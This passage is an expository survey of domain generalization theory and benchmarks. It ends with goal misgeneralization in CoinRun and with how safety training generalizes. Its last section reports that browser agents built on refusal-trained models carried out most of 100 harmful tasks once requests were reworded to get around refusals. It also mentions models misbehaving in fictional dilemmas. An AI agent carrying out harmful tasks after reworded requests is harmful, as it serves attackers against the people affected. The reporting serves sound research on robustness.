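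This idea entered domain generalization in 2011 with a medical problem. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of that work, describes the problem. A flow cytometer measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before making a diagnosis, a pathologist has to pick out the relevant cells by hand, such as lymphocytes when looking for leukaemia. Each patient is a domain, and a laboratory has records of many earlier patients whose cells an expert has labelled. The measurements vary from patient to patient, but each type of cell tends to be high or low on the same properties in everyone. The next patient's data doesn't have to be a mixture of earlier patients' data, as long as all the patients come from the same population.

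The guarantee holds for most domains drawn from the meta-distribution, but not for every possible target. If a predictor works for 90% of patients, a doctor with an unusual patient can't tell from this figure whether that patient is among the other 10%.

### A count with 1,000 candidates

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate predictors and knows the exact risk of each on every training domain. A candidate passes on a domain if its risk there is at most some threshold τ, and otherwise fails. Call a candidate bad if it fails on more than 10% of domains drawn from the meta-distribution. A bad candidate passes on one random domain with probability below 0.9, and on n independent ones with probability below 0.9^n. The probability that at least one bad candidate passes on all n is therefore below 1,000 × 0.9^n.

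For n = 94, the formula gives just under 0.05. With about 100 training domains, the learner can therefore be 95% confident that any candidate that passes on all of them fails on at most 10% of new domains. With three training domains, the formula gives 729, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability cannot exceed 1. The learner can then be 95% confident only that any candidate that passes on all three fails on at most 96% of new domains.

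The required number of domains grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 160 domains are enough for a million candidates. The candidates must be fixed before the learner sees the domains, but they can be neural networks trained on other data. An engineer could train 1,000 networks on some domains and use 94 others to choose among them. To check a single finished network, 29 new domains are enough if it passes on all of them.

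The count doesn't require domains to share a labelling or have overlapping inputs, yet it is consistent with the two-labellings argument. If more than 10% of domains produced an input like c and a candidate failed on all of them, 94 draws would almost certainly include at least one of these failures. If such domains are rarer, the candidate can fail on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

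### Average risk and risk on most domains

Many results bound only the average risk over the meta-distribution, which is a weaker guarantee. Dwork and colleagues point out that a predictor with an average error of 0.25 could be always right on three-quarters of domains and always wrong on the rest.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound of this kind for losses between 0 and 1. With n training domains, m examples from each, and confidence 1 − 2δ,

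average risk ≤ training loss + 2R_mn + 2R_n + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The Rademacher complexity R_n measures how well the class of predictors can fit random labels on n examples. Collecting more examples per domain reduces only the terms that contain m. At 95% confidence, the last term alone is 2.56 for three domains and 0.44 for 100. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 7,900 domains.

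A low average risk limits how many domains can have a high risk. By Markov's inequality, a predictor with an average risk of 0.05 has a risk above 0.5 on at most 10% of domains. Li and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which also accounts for how much the risk varies across domains. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the risk is at most 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11 on at least 90% of domains. But the learner has to estimate the standard deviation from the training domains, and a handful of domains gives a poor estimate.

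### The domain shattering dimension

Most classes of predictors are infinite, so the simple count doesn't apply to them directly. Dwork and colleagues replace the number of candidates with a measure of how freely a class H can do well on some domains and badly on others. Their only assumption about how the domains are related is that some predictor in H has an error rate of at most τ − α on every domain, where τ is the highest acceptable error rate and α is a margin.

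H shatters a set of domains if, for every subset, some predictor in H has error below τ − α on each domain in the subset and above τ on each of the others. The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. In the running example, τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so an error counts only if it is below 0.2 or above 0.3.

| Predictor | Output on a | Output on b | Error on D1 | Error on D2 |
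|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labelling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reversed labelling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the four predictors, one succeeds on both domains, one only on D1, one only on D2, and one on neither. They shatter the pair, so d is 2. Without the reversed labelling, no predictor fails on both domains, so d falls to 1. Shattering d domains takes at least 2^d predictors, so d is at most 9 for a class of 1,000 candidates.

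The learning algorithm is worst-source training, based on estimated errors. Suppose each domain supplies enough examples to estimate every predictor's error to within 0.01, and some predictor has a true error of at most τ − α − 0.02 everywhere. The chosen predictor then has a true error below τ − α on every training domain. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains on which its error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

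(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

The proof refines the simple count. It adds n imaginary domains to the n real ones and shuffles them all. If a predictor fails on a share q of new domains, the domains where it fails are unlikely to all end up in the imaginary half. For a fixed pattern of successes and failures, the probability of this is at most (1 − q/4)^n. By a combinatorial lemma, about n^(d log n) patterns are enough to represent every predictor in H. The logarithm of this number gives the d log² n term in the bound.

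Pooled training can fail in this setting. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one predictor has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. With many training domains, pooling selects the second predictor because its average error is lower, at 0.25. If the highest acceptable error is 0.3, that predictor fails on half of new domains. Worst-source training selects the first predictor if the training set includes a domain where the second predictor's error is 0.5, which happens with probability 7/8 when there are three training domains.

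In this example, the predictor with the lower average error has the higher worst-case error, so tuning a model for average performance on held-out domains does not always work for the worst case. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because their worst-case bound is lowest wherever their average-case bound is, which is true of the bounds but does not guarantee that the same predictor has the lowest error in both cases.

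### Whether fewer domains could be enough

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. A learner needs at least on the order of d/q training domains to keep the share of failing domains at q. They start with d shattered domains and give each one a twin, which mixes an easy domain, on which every predictor in H is right, with a copy of the original that has its labels reversed. For τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the reversed copy has a weight of 2/7, and every predictor has an error of at least 2/9 on at least one of the two domains in each pair.

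For each pair, a coin flip determines whether the meta-distribution contains the original or the twin. The meta-distribution puts most of its probability on the easy domain, so the informative domains rarely appear in training. For each domain it hasn't seen, a learner can only guess which version exists, so it fails on about half of these domains.

The twins may not belong to the original family of domains, so the lower bound applies to a slightly larger family. Some extension is necessary because, if no two domains in a family share any inputs, one predictor can be best on all of them. A learner that knows the family can then choose that predictor without any data, even if d is large. The match is also inexact because the lower bound uses a stricter error threshold (below 2/9 instead of 0.3 in this example) and lacks the log² n factor.

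If a class has VC dimension v, d is at most a constant times v log(1/α), so any class that can be learned from a single distribution can also be learned from finitely many random domains. Some classes reach this limit. Predictors on whole numbers that output 0 below some point and 1 from there on have VC dimension 1, but at τ = 0.3 they can shatter four domains with a margin of 0.01 and seven with a margin of 0.001.

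For large neural networks, this limit is far above the number of domains anyone has. The actual d can be much smaller if the domains are alike. Suppose every domain can be matched to one of ten representative domains so that no predictor's error differs between the two by more than α/2. Then d is at most 10. But Dwork and colleagues note that d is generally hard to compute, so an engineer can rarely use the formula to decide how many hospitals to recruit.

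The number of examples per domain matters too. Estimating every error to within 0.01 takes on the order of (v + log(n/δ))/0.01² examples from each domain. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) argues that the number required falls in inverse proportion to the number of domains, down to a fixed minimum. However, the proof relies on the false claim that one predictor trained on all the domains fits them at least as well as separate predictors, each trained on one domain. In fact, the separate predictors fit at least as well as the single one. If half the domains label an input 1 and the other half label it 0, separate predictors make no errors and any single predictor has an average error of ½, but Zheng's bound still approaches zero as the data grow.

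### Giving the predictor information about the domain

"Put me straight to sleep" is negative in a film review and positive in a mattress review, so a single predictor cannot classify it correctly in both without information about the domain. In marginal transfer learning, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, the predictor f(P, x) takes the domain's input distribution P as well as the input x. In practice, a sample of unlabelled inputs from the new domain stands in for P, and this sample is needed for prediction but not for training.

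Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm measures the similarity of two examples by multiplying the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of the distributions they came from. A labelled cell therefore has the most influence on predictions for similar cells in patients with similar blood samples. They prove that the average risk approaches the best achievable by any such f as the number of domains and the number of samples from each domain grow.

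If the input distribution determines the correct labelling, the best f does as well on almost every new domain as a classifier designed for that domain. The cell-sorting task roughly meets this condition, because pathologists label a new patient's cells using only plots of the unlabelled measurements. The condition fails if two domains have identical inputs but opposite labels. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that earlier work had not established when this kind of information helps or how to detect that it has failed.

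Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, show when it helps to give a predictor a description of the domain. Any description is allowed, such as a sample of the domain's inputs or the age of the person who supplied the labels. They compare the lowest possible average error with and without the description. The difference is at most the probability that the best predictions with and without it disagree. It is at least the expected margin in those cases, where the margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

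Suppose the phrase "put me straight to sleep" appears equally often in film and mattress reviews, and is a complaint in 90% of the film reviews and praise in 90% of the mattress reviews where it appears. A predictor without access to the category is wrong half the time, while one with access is wrong 10% of the time. The two disagree in half the cases, with a margin of 0.8, so the lower bound on the improvement is 0.4, which equals the actual improvement.

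Posterior drift means that the most probable label for the same input differs between domains. If the margin is always at least some fixed value, using a domain description improves on pooling by at least half that value times the probability that two randomly drawn descriptions lead to different best predictions for the same input. If the same function of the input is the best classifier in every domain, a description cannot reduce the lowest possible error, and pooling is enough. This holds under shared labelling and whenever the input reveals the domain. A description can still help a model that is too simple to represent the best classifier, but the benefit disappears as the model becomes more flexible.

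The experiments broadly follow this pattern. For image styles, where one classifier should work for every style, adding a text description of the style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small image model and left it at 98.6% with a large one. For Amazon reviewers, the description was 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings. It raised average accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4% on 1,334 reviewers not in the training data.

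The largest improvement was on a dataset in which people had rated the sentiment of sentences and often disagreed. Adding each annotator's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%, a surprisingly large effect for facts such as age and the region where someone grew up. If any of the test annotators also labelled training sentences, part of the improvement could come from the model recognising them by their detailed profiles. The reviewer experiment is better evidence about new domains.

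### Predicting sets of labels

When domains disagree about the label, a predictor can also return several labels. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) require the returned set to include each label in at least a chosen share, such as 90%, of the cases where that label is correct. Their guarantee bounds the share of new domains that miss this target. Since a predictor could meet the target by always returning every label, they also train it to return small sets.

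The number of domains needed again depends on a shattering dimension. Tsibulsky and colleagues define this dimension using a single cut-off between success and failure, and for linear predictors with two or more features it is infinite unless one restricts the domains. This is consistent with the finite limit of Dwork and colleagues, whose definition includes a margin between success and failure, because their limit grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero.

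They obtain a finite dimension by assuming that the inputs for each label are normally distributed, with a covariance that is the same in every domain up to scale. If a linear predictor meets the target on all training domains, the number of domains needed to keep the failing share below q is then of order

|Y|² (p + log(|Y|/δ)) / q²,

where |Y| is the number of labels and p the number of features. For two labels, ten features, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 5,500 domains if the unstated constant is 1.

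Their experiments use neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. On satellite images, where each combination of region and year is a domain, an ordinary classifier met the 90% target on 8% of unseen domains. The set-valued method met it on 72%, with 1.1 labels per image on average. On tissue scans from new patients, the figures were 63% and 71%. A more cautious method reached 93% on the scans, but returned an average of 1.79 of the two possible labels, so it usually didn't determine whether there was a tumour.

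### Bounds that use the geometry of the domains

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, return to average risk. They assume shared labelling, independently drawn source domains, and a limit C on how far any domain can be from the average domain. C is the largest exponentiated Rényi divergence, at α = 2, from a domain to that average. They also assume that the feature space is positively curved, like a sphere, with curvature of at least K.

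Their bound contains a term proportional to √((C − 1)/(Kn)) for n source domains, in addition to the usual terms for model complexity and the number of examples per domain. Fewer domains are therefore enough when the domains are close to their average. If the limit C holds for every domain, the Rényi bound also limits the risk on each one to √(C × average risk) for losses up to 1, because the risk on the average domain equals the average risk. With C = 2 and an average risk of 0.02, no domain has a risk above 0.2.

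The role of curvature is harder to interpret. Halving all distances between features makes the curvature four times as large and need not change any prediction. The bound seems to improve, but the proof also assumes that differences in risk are no larger than distances between domains, which is harder to satisfy when distances shrink. To test their theory, Wang and colleagues placed features on spheres of different sizes and found that smaller spheres usually reduced the generalization error, defined as target risk minus training loss. But smaller spheres also limit what the model can represent, and a higher training loss can reduce the generalization error without lowering the target risk.

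### Whether real domains are random draws

All these results assume that domains are sampled at random, but the sampling is often far from random. The four styles in PACS were chosen because they look different. A shop opens a travel category because it expects to sell travel goods. A guarantee based on data from large research hospitals might cover another such hospital, but not rural clinics, which had no chance of being in the sample.

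The premise that domains are drawn at random is most plausible when there are many domains of one kind and someone actually samples them that way. Patients at one laboratory come close, and so do reviewers on one website when researchers split them randomly into training and test groups. Even then, the guarantee covers people like those already in the records, but not necessarily people who join later.

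Domains can also depend on one another. Suppose 94 hospitals belong to ten chains, and the hospitals in each chain are so similar that a predictor passes at all of them or at none. The 94 hospitals then count as only ten independent draws. The bound for 1,000 candidates rises from 0.05 to 1,000 × 0.9^10, or about 349, which guarantees nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

If the meta-distribution changes after training, a weaker guarantee can still hold when the density ratio between the new and old meta-distributions is bounded, just as with inputs. If no kind of domain becomes more than three times as common, a predictor that failed on at most 10% of domains now fails on at most 30%. This bound doesn't cover kinds of domain that never occurred before, and the predictor could fail on all of them. If they make up a fifth of new domains and the rest still follow the old meta-distribution,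 the predictor could fail on up to 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28% of new domains. An engineer can check for past changes by training on older domains and testing on the most recent ones, but must still assume how large the next change will be.

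## Results on held-out domains and in new deployment situations

To test a method for domain generalization, researchers usually hold out one domain, train on the others and measure accuracy on the held-out domain. They rarely know whether this domain is close to a mixture of the training domains, outside their convex hull but within the training support, or partly outside the support. The results therefore show how models perform when nobody has verified the assumptions behind the bounds.

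### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods but had tested them with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image datasets under identical conditions. The study held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per method, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Its test suite, DomainBed, is still in use in 2026.

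| Method | How it uses the training domains | Mean accuracy on held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Ignores them | 67.0% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Looks for features with the same best classifier in every domain | 66.0% |
| DANN | Learns features that a discriminator can't assign to a domain | 66.4% |
| CORAL | Matches the means and covariances of the features | 67.2% |

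The other four methods scored between 66.1% and 67.1%. Several of these methods reduce a quantity that appears in a bound. Group DRO targets the worst-source risk, while DANN and CORAL make the sources harder to tell apart. None beat pooled training by more than 0.2 points. Group DRO fell behind pooled training mostly because of DomainNet, a large set of images of objects in several visual styles, where it scored 33.7% and pooled training scored 41.2%.

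The network and the tuning mattered far more than the method. On PACS, pooled training had reached 71.6% accuracy in the experiments of Albuquerque and colleagues, but it reached 85.7% in those of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who attribute their strong results to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning.

Tuning also requires an assumption about the target. Choosing settings by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains assumes that the target resembles those domains, while choosing them by accuracy on a left-out training domain assumes that domains are random draws from a meta-distribution. Switching from the first procedure to the second lowered the average accuracy of pooled training from 67.0% to 63.8%. About four-fifths of that fall comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for tuning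 leaves only one for training. Even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed tuning on the test domain, pooled training reached only 68.9% and the best method 69.4%.

### Natural shifts in WILDS

Some of DomainBed's shifts are artificial, such as the colours in Colored MNIST, whereas those in *WILDS* arise in real applications. A classifier for detecting tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. A code-completion model's accuracy on method and class names fell from 75.4% to 67.9% on new software projects.

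A drop like this can come from the domain shift or from the new domain being harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to count where the plants grow closer together. *WILDS* separates the two causes where there are enough data, by training a second model partly on examples from the test domains. On North American wheat fields, a detector trained only on images from elsewhere scored 49.6%, and one whose training data included some of the North American images scored 63.3%. The test images are similar in both cases, so the 13.7-point difference is due to the shift rather than difficulty. The hospital figures above have no such control, so part of that drop could reflect harder slides.

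*WILDS* also compared pooled training with CORAL, invariant risk minimization and group DRO. The only clear improvement was in detecting toxic online comments, where the domains are demographic groups. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.0% with pooled training to 70.0% with group DRO. All these groups appeared in the training data, so the targets were in the hull, the case worst-source training is designed for. On satellite images from familiar regions but new years, group DRO was slightly less accurate than pooled training in the worst region (30.8% against 32.3%). Group DRO also didn't help on the tissue slides from a new hospital.

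These drops are not typical of all shifts, because *WILDS* consists of datasets chosen because accuracy fell on them. It also lists shifts that didn't reduce accuracy appreciably, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars and new product categories in sentiment analysis of Amazon reviews. The shop that opens a travel category may therefore lose little accuracy, although no bound implies this. Differences between reviewers were more serious. On reviews by people absent from the training data, accuracy averaged about 72% but was only 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

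### Whether specialised methods have pulled ahead

The pooled-training baseline, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), has improved since 2020. *ERM++* (2023) strengthened it by tuning settings that earlier comparisons had neglected, such as training length and initial weights. Zhu and colleagues' theory, described earlier, gives one reason why pooled training is hard to beat on image benchmarks: one classifier suits every domain, so domain information can add little.

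Some specialised methods now do slightly better than pooled training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average of 59.8% for pooled training on four DomainBed datasets and 61.9% for SAGM, both with the network that DomainBed used. SAGM looks for weights at which small changes hardly affect the loss, rather than aligning domains. Pooled training with a newer network also averaged 61.9%, so changing the network raised the average as much as changing the method. On photographs from wildlife cameras, however, the newer network scored 42.0%, five points below the old one.

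The same comparison shows how much results depend on the test procedure. Invariant risk minimization averages 52.2% in it, but 58.7% in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's figures for the same four datasets. This 6.5-point gap is larger than most of the gaps between methods. Results for pooled training differ by less than a point between the two papers. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* describes similar sensitivity to networks and test procedures when models classify movements from phone sensors.

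The largest recent re-evaluation covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of training and test domains. They used the same tuning procedure for every method. The table gives three of their results, and the last column is for a model trained on the target domain.

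| Task | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen activities, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently the best. The method that did best on kitchen activities came last on motor faults, behind pooled training. However, the results in their tables are slightly more favourable to these methods than that conclusion suggests. One of them, MOOSA, has a higher mean accuracy than pooled training in all ten main comparisons, by between 1 and 8 points. It adds side tasks to training, such as predicting one kind of input from another.

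The motor data also show that accuracy on one held-out domain is a poor guide to accuracy on another. There are four domains, one for each operating condition. Pooled training was 84% accurate when the second condition was held out and 42% accurate when the first was. An engineer with data from only the last three conditions could have held out each in turn, found accuracies that looked acceptable, and then deployed a model that was 42% accurate under the first condition.

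Wang and colleagues trained models on one, two and three source domains from three image collections and measured the gap between target error and training error. The gap generally shrank as they added domains. The exceptions were photographs in PACS, where it fluctuated, and clip art in Office-Home, where the number of domains made less difference.

Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, report much larger gains, of up to 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. They assume that each domain transforms the same underlying inputs in its own way, as when hospitals stain the same kinds of tissue with different colours. Their method learns these transformations from the training domains and requires the predictor to give the same answer before and after each one. If a predictor did this for every possible domain, its risk would be identical in all of them, because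 the transformations change neither the prediction nor the correct label. But the method can learn only the transformations found in its training domains, so a different kind of scanner at a new hospital could alter the images in a way the predictor never learned to ignore.

### What large-scale pretraining changes

Most current image models start from a network already trained on a huge collection of web data. CLIP, a common choice, was trained to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. Such pretraining may have included images from a domain that is absent from the labelled sources.

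*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters for drawings, paintings and other renditions, which researchers had long used to test models trained on photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and applied them to a collection of 200 million images similar to CLIP's training data. At least 7.9% of the collection, about 16 million images, were renditions. An earlier cleaning of the data had removed close copies of the test images but left at least 11 million renditions.

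They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images. When all the images were photographs, accuracy on a cleaned set of renditions was 17.8%. Replacing 16 million of the photographs with renditions raised it to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on photographs by only about one point. The result didn't depend much on the amount of data. For training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, a model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate on most kinds of rendition as one trained on an ordinary web sample of the same size. So CLIP's success on renditions came largely from having renditions in its pretraining mixture.

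A model can also have seen similar images without having learned much from them. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked up the most similar pretraining image for each test image in five DomainBed datasets. This similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. A better predictor was how closely the pretrained model associated the image with the name of its correct label. They divided the test images by this score:

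| Training after pretraining | Accuracy on well-learned images | Accuracy on poorly learned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Pooled training on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training on all domains, including the target | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Pooled training on the sources made the pretrained model worse on both groups. The most successful methods limit how far the model can move from its pretrained state, and Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. Part of the difference between the two groups arises because the poorly learned images are harder, often with a small object. Even a model trained on the target domain does 15 points worse on them. Computing the score also requires the correct label, so an engineer can't use it to sort a new domain's unlabelled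 images in advance.

Identifying animals in wildlife photographs from new camera locations remains difficult with or without pretraining. CLIPood identified 58.5% of the animals, and training on all the locations raised this to 92.4%.

### Whether distance predicts error

Bounds with a distance term suggest that error should grow as a domain moves away from the sources. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this on many models from pooled training, using three standard datasets. They found that the 2007 theory behind the H-divergence bounds does not tightly explain the errors on held-out domains. Other quantities, including the uncertainty of the model's predictions and the maximum mean discrepancy, predicted these errors better, although no theory connects them to the error. The maximum mean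 discrepancy is itself a distance between distributions, so the negative result doesn't extend to every distance.

If a good classifier can distinguish every held-out domain from the sources, γ is close to its maximum of 2 for all of them. The bound still holds for each domain, but it can't be used to predict which domains will be harder.

Distance also doesn't show whether a shift will raise or lower the error, and it can do either, as the example of sarcastic reviews showed. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) makes the same point about models for tabular data. In its experiments on personal incomes and hospital readmissions, the distribution changed without harming accuracy, so an alarm based only on the size of a shift would go off needlessly.

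The most favourable evidence that distance predicts loss of accuracy also comes from tables. *TabMF* (2026) trained a network to represent a whole dataset as a point in space, then measured the distance between the training and test data in nine tasks. Ranking the tasks by distance gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.93). The paper warns that nine tasks are too few to show that one distance measure is better than another. Its measure is also not γ, the distance to the nearest mixture of the training domains, but the distance to the training data as they were, which can be large even when γ is small.

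Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on the target domain from unlabelled target data, for example from how confident the model's answers are. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificial corruptions, such as added noise, which earlier studies had mostly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as a new camera location or a new source of images. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) also used corrupted images, and found that measures of sharpness, meaning how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, predict generalization fairly consistently on both clean and corrupted images. Given the *ODP-Bench* results, this finding may not carry over to natural shifts.

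Engineers could still use a bound that predicts poorly as a safety margin, provided they can calculate it. *ODD* (2025) notes that the calculation is usually hard because the divergences are difficult to estimate.

### New deployment situations

A new deployment situation here means a target domain whose position relative to the training domains is unknown. Held-out domains approximate this, but researchers choose them and have their labels.

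For a language model, an input is everything in its context, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. The label is an acceptable response, and the loss is some judgement of how bad the actual response is. A domain is a distribution over these inputs and labels, such as customer-service chats in German. The bounds assume that the inputs don't depend on the predictor. But an agent acts over many steps, and its actions affect what it sees next, so two agents given the same task can get different inputs. One way around this is to treat the starting situation as the input and the complete run as the output.

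The analyst also chooses where one domain ends and the next begins, and this choice changes the hull. Suppose 99% of a model's training cases are chats and 1% are tasks with software tools, and the model is then used only for tool tasks of the same kind. If all the training data count as one domain, the target is outside the hull, and the density-ratio bound multiplies the training risk by 100. If chats and tool tasks count as two domains, the target is in the hull, and the bound is the risk on tool tasks. Dividing the data more finely always gives a hull at least as large, but it requires an estimate of the risk on each part, and the worst of those risks cannot decrease. In the extreme case where every input is its own domain, the hull contains every distribution on the training support, and the worst-source risk is the largest loss on any single input.

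Checking coverage requires both the training data and examples of deployment inputs. Before release, the developer has the training data but can only guess at the inputs. A hospital or company using the model has its own inputs but usually can't see the training data, and an outside auditor may have neither. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could check because they worked with a public collection and were looking for one type of image that people can recognise at a glance. Even so, their strict classifiers left 64% of the images in an ambiguous category. There is no agreed list of situations to look for in a language model's training data.

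### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels and earns a reward for taking a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

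Treat each level as an input, and let the loss be 1 if the agent fails to take the coin and 0 otherwise. Suppose a share s of the training levels have the coin in a random place. The average failure rate in training is then

R_train = (1 − s) R_end + s R_random ≥ s R_random,

and dividing by s gives

R_random ≤ R_train / s.

This is the density-ratio bound with C = 1/s. At s = 2%, the factor is 50, so an agent that fails on 0.5% of training levels fails on at most 25% of levels with a randomly placed coin. The limit is 5% at s = 10%, but at s = 0.5% it is 100%, which is no restriction.

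The bound is exact for an agent that always succeeds when the coin is at the end and always fails when it is placed at random. At s = 2%, that agent succeeds on 98% of training levels, so a high success rate in training is reassuring only if the failure rate is well below s. An engineer who can identify the levels with random coins should measure the failure rate on them directly, because this gives a better estimate than the bound.

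There is no bound when s = 0. The rules "take the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward on every training level, so the two-labellings argument applies again. In the experiment, the agents mostly learned to go to the end.

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. As the share rose, agents ran past the coin less often in the test. This agrees with the bound but is not evidence for it, because the bound follows from arithmetic and would hold whatever the agents did. The experiment does show that agents learn from the rare levels that distinguish the two rules.

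Two later papers try to make agents learn the intended rule more reliably. Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, present an agent that pursues the coin without any new reward information from the test levels. Since the training rewards fit both rules, the preference for the coin must come from an assumption built into the method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, instead train the agent to minimize its worst-case regret, where regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the agent's own. They prove that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the highest average reward but not to the lowest worst-case regret. This difference comes from the factor 1/s, since an average gives little weight to rare levels that a worst case counts in full. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based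 training methods were more robust than ordinary training but didn't always find the best solution. The proof requires that training can reach the levels on which the two goals differ.

### Safety training tested outside its training situations

Developers train language models to behave well and refuse harmful requests, but they can cover only some of the situations in which people will use the models. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used 100 harmful tasks to test whether refusals learned in chats carry over to agents that operate a web browser. Models that refused such requests as chatbots often carried them out as agents. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and one based on o1-preview attempted 63. Both models are old, so the results are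 weak evidence about current agents. The correct response to a harmful request is to refuse it in either setting, so the agents failed under something close to shared labelling.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared ways of training older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. One test placed the model in fictional dilemmas and measured how often it misbehaved. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting. It also helped to train on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why.

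A possible explanation is that many rules of behaviour fit a set of narrow cases, but fewer also fit the reasons for those cases. Teaching reasons would then work like using a smaller hypothesis class, but nobody has shown that it excludes the wrong rules. The success also does not seem to be general. Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

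None of these results confirms a bound. A test could do that only if someone had first calculated a limit on the failure rate from the training results and a measured relation between the training and test situations. Nobody has measured how far ethical advice is from fictional dilemmas, or how probable browser tasks were in the refusal training. If that probability was zero, the density-ratio bound allowed any refusal rate, so the browser agents' failures don't contradict it either. Pretraining makes the relation harder to establish, because a situation missing from the safety training may be common in the web text the model learned from first.

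The guarantees for randomly drawn domains don't help much here, because researchers choose their audits deliberately, to look for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

Developers could get a bound like the one for CoinRun by including agent tasks in the safety training and measuring the failures. If such tasks made up 5% of the training cases and the model failed on 0.2% of all cases, it would fail on at most 4% of agent tasks drawn in the same way. This bound would not hold against an attacker, who can keep rewording a request until the model fails.
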